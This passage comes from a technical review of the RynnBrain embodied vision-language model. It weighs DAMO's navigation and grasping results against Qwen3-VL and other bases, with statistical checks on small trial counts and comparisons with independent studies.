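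A planner can also replace the growing conversation with a short summary that it rewrites as the task goes on, as in *Explicit Language Memory for Long-Horizon Planning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026). A person can read the summary to check what the robot has marked as finished and what went wrong. But as with a map of the flat, any detail the robot didn't record is lost.

RynnBrain 1.1 uses none of these methods. Li and colleagues report no new trials of a separate planner, and they list long-term memory among the things they still want to add.

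## Is RynnBrain a better starting point than Qwen3-VL for controlling a robot?

RynnBrain is probably the better starting point for the kinds of robot task that DAMO tests. After the same navigation training, RynnBrain-2B reached its goal 7.2 percentage points more often than Qwen3-VL-2B. A first comparison of grasping had only 30 trials per model, too few to show which was better. In a larger comparison in July 2026, robots completed 52 of 60 long tasks with RynnBrain 1.1 as the base and 36 of 60 with a Qwen base. But DAMO ran all of these tests itself, and other groups that gave similar pairs of models the same robot training got mixed results.

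### Why give both models the same training?

RynnBrain-2B and Qwen3-VL-2B differ only in their parameter values, which DAMO's embodied pretraining changed. If a team trains both on the same robot data with the same settings, a consistent difference in the results must come from that pretraining.

DAMO's answer format was unfamiliar to Qwen3-VL, which probably put it at a disadvantage on RynnBrain-Bench. Identical training also removes most of that disadvantage, because both models learn the same outputs.

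The comparison still can't show which of DAMO's data helped. Chance also affects the result, because training the same model on the same data in a different order can make it better or worse.

### Following directions through a building

RynnBrain-Nav follows written directions, such as "leave the bedroom, pass the dining table and stop beside the sofa". It receives a picture from the robot's camera, chooses to move forward, turn left, turn right or stop, and then receives a new picture. DAMO took this format, a conversation that alternates between pictures and actions, from *StreamVLN* (2025).

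With steps of 30 centimetres and turns of 15 degrees, a robot needs about 33 moves to cover ten metres of corridor and six to turn a right angle. At 640 by 480 pixels, 54 pictures would reach DAMO's token limit, so a longer route needs smaller pictures or a way to shorten the history. *StreamVLN* keeps the latest dialogue turns in full and compresses older pictures.

Dang and colleagues trained the models on 450,000 clips of correct routes through 60 scanned buildings and 300,000 samples from the ScaleVLN collection. They tested them in the Habitat simulator on two sets of directions, R2R and RxR, in buildings the models had not been trained on. An episode counts as a success if the robot stops within three metres of the goal.

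The tests also measure efficiency with a score called SPL, the average over all episodes of

S × L / max(P, L),

where S is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, L is the length of the shortest route, and P is the distance the robot travelled. A robot that takes 12.5 metres to complete a 10-metre route scores 0.8.

On the R2R navigation test, the 2B version of RynnBrain beat Qwen3-VL of the same size by 7.2 points in success rate and 7.6 in SPL, which also accounts for path length. The test has about 1,800 episodes, so using a different sample of episodes would typically change the difference by less than two points. Dang and colleagues report that RynnBrain also led at the two larger sizes.

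The 30B-A3B mixture of experts did not beat the 8B models. Dang and colleagues suggest that navigation may not make good use of the experts, or that the model needs a different training method. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *VLM4VLA* when they trained several sizes of Qwen3-VL to control simulated robot arms. The 30B-A3B model scored about the same as the 8B in two simulators and 13.5 points lower in a third.

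### How much of the lead survives better training?

DAMO compared the two bases before using DAgger, a method that lets a model learn from its own mistakes. A model trained only on correct routes gets no practice recovering from a wrong turn. DAgger has the model steer through the buildings itself, then adds the places it reached and the correct actions there to the training set.

Success on R2R rose from 50.6% to 56.4% after one round of DAgger and 58.5% after two, while a third round added almost nothing. DAgger added about as much as starting from RynnBrain had added for the 2B model. *Efficient-VLN* (2025) also reports large gains from DAgger, with success rising by 7.5 points on R2R and 11.8 on RxR.

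Dang and colleagues don't report results for a Qwen3-VL model trained with the same DAgger rounds. Those rounds train a model to recover from errors, and they could give Qwen3-VL some of the abilities RynnBrain already had. If so, the gap between the finished models would be smaller than 7.2 points.

*PanoVLN* (2026) suggests that the choice of base may matter much less in a strong navigation system than it did in DAMO's comparison. Its system, which has a panoramic view and a component for 3D geometry, reached 76.2% on R2R with an ordinary Qwen3-VL-4B as its base. Replacing that base with Qwen2.5-VL-7B or Qwen3.5-4B changed success by only about one point.

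### Reaching the goal without stopping

The finished RynnBrain-Nav-8B succeeded in 58.6% of R2R episodes, but it came close enough to the goal at some point in 71.6%. In the other 13%, it passed the right place and then stopped somewhere else or not at all. The last column divides the success rate by the share of episodes in which the robot came near the goal:

| System | Success | Came near the goal | SPL | Success after coming near |
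|---|---|---|---|---|
| RynnBrain-Nav-8B | 58.6% | 71.6% | 49.6 | 82% |
| *StreamVLN* | 56.9% | 64.2% | 51.9 | 89% |
| ETPNav (panoramic view and depth) | 57.0% | 65.0% | 49.0 | 88% |
| *PanoVLN* with Qwen3-VL-4B | 76.2% | 81.5% | 70.4 | 93% |

Dang and colleagues conclude that the model finds the general area well but stops imprecisely. That seems right, though detours could explain part of the gap, since they give a robot more chances to pass the goal by accident. RynnBrain's routes are less direct than StreamVLN's. In successful episodes, the shortest route averages 85% of the distance RynnBrain travelled, compared with 91% for StreamVLN.

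On RxR, RynnBrain-Nav succeeded in 56.1% of episodes, ahead of StreamVLN's 52.9%, but it followed the described route less closely. Some results are better in the technical report's text than in its table. The average distance from the goal on RxR is 4.92 metres in the text but 6.20 in the table. The R2R distance is also described as the lowest and the SPL as second-best, but in the table ETPNav stopped closer to the goal, and both StreamVLN and ScaleVLN had a higher SPL.

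### From a box and a point to a movement

RynnBrain-VLA, built on RynnBrain-2B, turns one step of a plan into arm movements. For the thin pen on the desk, the instruction would include the planner's box and affordance point. The model combines these coordinates with the camera images and the arm's state.

Its output is an action chunk, a short run of movements that the model produces together. Arm movements are continuous quantities, and DAMO generates them by flow matching instead of writing them as tokens. In training, the software takes a chunk A from a human demonstration and a chunk N of random numbers, and mixes them:

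X = (1 − t) × N + t × A.

The mixture is pure noise at t = 0 and the real movement at t = 1. The model receives the mixture, t and all the information available to the robot, and learns to predict the direction from noise to movement, A − N.

To act, the model starts with random numbers and changes them in small steps, each in the direction it predicts. Suppose one number in the chunk should be a movement of 4 centimetres to the right, and its random start is −1. The correct direction is 4 − (−1) = 5, so ten steps of 0.5 take the number from −1 to 4. The model adjusts all the numbers in the chunk together.

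The random start also avoids averaging two good answers, which was the problem with the two identical bowls. Different starting numbers can lead the arm to the left or the right of a cup, while an average of the two paths would lead straight into it.

DAMO added only three small layers, which convert the noisy actions, the value of t and the output. RynnBrain's own network does the rest of the computation. Because the actions come last in the sequence, the model can process the pictures and instruction once and reuse the results at every refinement step.

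### Thirty attempts to pick up the right object

Dang and colleagues trained RynnBrain-VLA and a Qwen3-VL version the same way, with 60,000 updates on the same demonstrations. They also fine-tuned π0.5, which had already learned from large amounts of robot data, and gave it the same kind of instruction. They tested each policy (a model that chooses a robot's actions) ten times on each of three tasks. Two tasks had four objects on the table and the third had six, with random positions and targets.

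| Result in 30 trials | RynnBrain-VLA | Qwen3-VL version | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Touched the right object first | 29 | 30 | 17 |
| Picked up any object | 24 | 18 | 20 |
| Picked up the right object | 23 | 18 | 14 |

Dang and colleagues attribute RynnBrain's advantage to its practice in pointing, which they say made its localisation more accurate. But the Qwen3-VL version went to the right object every time, so their results don't show that this practice helped with choosing the object. RynnBrain did better at closing the gripper successfully. Its pretraining may have taught it more about where to hold things, but these trials don't test this.

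The difference of five successes could also be chance. The standard error, the typical size of a random error in the difference between the two success rates, is

√(0.77 × 0.23 / 30 + 0.60 × 0.40 / 30) ≈ 0.12.

The observed lead is 17 points, but the range within two standard errors runs from 7 points behind to 40 points ahead. Assigning the 41 successes at random among the 60 trials would produce a gap of five or more successes between the models about 27% of the time. DAMO would have needed roughly 120 trials per model to have a good chance of detecting a true difference of this size.

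The lead over π0.5 is more convincing, because a gap of nine or more appears in only about 3% of random deals. But π0.5 had to learn DAMO's coordinate notation from a small set of demonstrations, while Qwen3-VL and RynnBrain already used the scale from 0 to 1000. π0.5's poor choice of objects may therefore be weak evidence of how it would do with ordinary instructions.

### The planner and the controller together

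DAMO also connected RynnBrain-Plan to RynnBrain-VLA on a Franka arm. Dang and colleagues show examples of tasks the two models completed together, but they don't report a success rate.

The grasping results suggest that long tasks would be difficult. The hardest table in the planning trials had nine things to put away. If the arm picked up the right object in 23 of 30 attempts, it would get through nine pickups without an error in only

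(23/30)⁹ ≈ 9%

of cases, even if it never failed to put anything down. The planner could order another attempt after a failed grasp, which would improve the odds considerably. A useful test would count these recoveries.

### One set of outputs for different robots

For RynnBrain 1.1, Li and colleagues redesigned the output so that one policy could learn from several robots. A robot with grippers and one with five-fingered hands need different commands, but both have to move their arms towards an object. The new policy has 81 output numbers, in fixed groups:

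| Body part | Numbers |
|---|---|
| Arm joints | 14 |
| Position and orientation of the arms' ends | 18 |
| Grippers | 2 |
| Hands | 40 |
| Torso | 4 |
| Head | 3 |

Each robot uses only some of the numbers. The two-armed Astribot S1 uses 23, for its arm joints, grippers, torso and head. The Tianji-Wuji system uses 54, for its arm joints and hands. A mask leaves the unused numbers out of the training loss, so each robot's data trains only the outputs it uses. Data from both robots trains the outputs for the arm joints.

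The policy predicts movements in chunks of 32, or 736 numbers for the Astribot. It starts computing a new chunk after every five movements while the robot continues with the old one. To avoid a jerk when the robot switches chunks, the software steers the new chunk towards the movements the robot will make before the computation finishes.

### Sixty trials per policy

Li and colleagues then repeated the comparison of bases on three longer tasks. On the Astribot, the robot had to pour petals out of a container until it was empty, and to pour wine into a glass and put the glass on the table. The Tianji-Wuji had to pick up spatulas with its hands. Each policy had 20 trials per task, with the objects in random starting positions:

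| Policy | Petals | Wine | Spatulas | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RynnBrain-VLA | 17 | 16 | 19 | 52 of 60 (86.67%) |
| Qwen-based policy | 13 | 13 | 10 | 36 of 60 (60%) |
| GR00T N1.7 | 15 | 13 | 16 | 44 of 60 (73.33%) |
| π0.5 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 39 of 60 (65%) |

GR00T N1.7 is NVIDIA's general-purpose VLA. The Qwen-based policy used the same demonstrations, training settings and chunk length as RynnBrain-VLA. Its base was presumably Qwen3.5, the starting point for RynnBrain 1.1, so this comparison tests the newer pair of models.

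The July instructions had no coordinates, so the policy had to find the bottle and the glass itself, whereas in February the box and point already gave the locations. RynnBrain's training in locating things therefore had more chance to help in July, which could be one reason for the larger lead.

Two standard errors on either side give these ranges for RynnBrain's lead in both rounds:

| RynnBrain-VLA compared with | Lead in points | Range |
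|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL version, February | 17 | −7 to 40 |
| π0.5, February | 30 | 6 to 54 |
| Qwen-based policy, July | 27 | 11 to 42 |
| π0.5, July | 22 | 7 to 37 |
| GR00T N1.7, July | 13 | −1 to 28 |

The July trials leave little doubt that this RynnBrain policy was better than this Qwen-based one on the three tasks taken together. The lead over GR00T is less certain, and it is weaker evidence about RynnBrain as a base because GR00T has a different design and used chunks of 40 movements.

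More than half of RynnBrain's lead over the Qwen-based policy came from the spatula task, where RynnBrain succeeded in 19 trials and the Qwen-based policy in 10. Each spatula trial had three stages, and the share of stages completed, which Li and colleagues also report, implies that the Qwen-based policy completed only 3 of the 30 stages in its ten failed trials. It usually failed at the start, perhaps because of one particular weakness in using the hands. On the two Astribot tasks alone, RynnBrain's lead was 17.5 points, with a range from −2 to 37.

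Repeating the trials would not show whether that weakness came from Qwen or from an unlucky training run. *RoboSeed* (2026), which compares several Qwen bases given the same robot training, warns that one run per base can't establish that one is better. The differences it found were small, with Qwen3-VL-4B succeeding in 85.52% of simulated trials and Qwen3.5-4B in 85.50%. A 27-point lead would be surprisingly large if it came only from luck in training, but only repeating the training could show how much luck contributed.

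Li and colleagues also trained one policy on several tasks and robots together, and it succeeded in 55 of 60 trials. They suggest that data from the different robots reinforce each other. This is plausible, but the three extra successes, all on the wine task, could easily be due to chance.

DAMO chose the tasks, collected the demonstrations and judged the results. The report gives a fixed success criterion for each task but doesn't mention hiding from the judges which policy was running. The choice of tasks alone can change success rates greatly. *RynnUnify* (Zhu, Hou and colleagues, 2026), a later DAMO report, tested GR00T N1.7 and π0.5 on three other Astribot tasks, such as swapping two small blocks. The two models succeeded in 26.7% and 25.0% of trials, compared with 70% and 62.5% on the petals and wine tasks.

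### Do other groups find that embodied training helps?

Zhang and colleagues, from Tsinghua University and Alibaba's own Qwen Team, found no benefit from this kind of extra training. They gave different VLMs the same robot training and the same small output layer, then tested them in simulators. One was RoboBrain 2.0, a version of Qwen2.5-VL trained further on pointing, planning and trajectories, much as DAMO trained Qwen3-VL. It controlled the simulated arm less well than the original Qwen2.5-VL model.

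They also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL on several kinds of robot-related questions. Training on 1.4 million pointing examples improved its pointing by about 20% but not its control of the arm. A mixture that included a lot of general data did the least harm, leaving the model almost as good at controlling the arm as the original. About a quarter of RynnBrain's mixture is general data, which may have protected it from the same decline.

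In *EmbodiedMidtrain*, Du, Guo and colleagues (2026) used the same robot training but got the opposite result by choosing the data differently. They trained a small classifier to pick out images and questions that resembled robot data, then trained Qwen3-VL-2B further on about a million of them. The further-trained model did better than the original in three simulators. With InternVL3.5-1B, the other base they trained this way, the lead over the original appeared early in the robot training and kept growing.

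Their pool included RefSpatial and Robo2VLM, which DAMO also used for RynnBrain. But Zhang and colleagues had found that training Qwen2.5-VL on Robo2VLM alone made it slightly worse at control. The mixture of data seems to matter more than whether the data come from robots, and we can't predict RynnBrain's results from either study.

Neither group tested RynnBrain. Its 2B weights are public, and both studies include results for Qwen3-VL-2B, so giving RynnBrain-2B the same robot training would provide the independent comparison that DAMO's trials lack.
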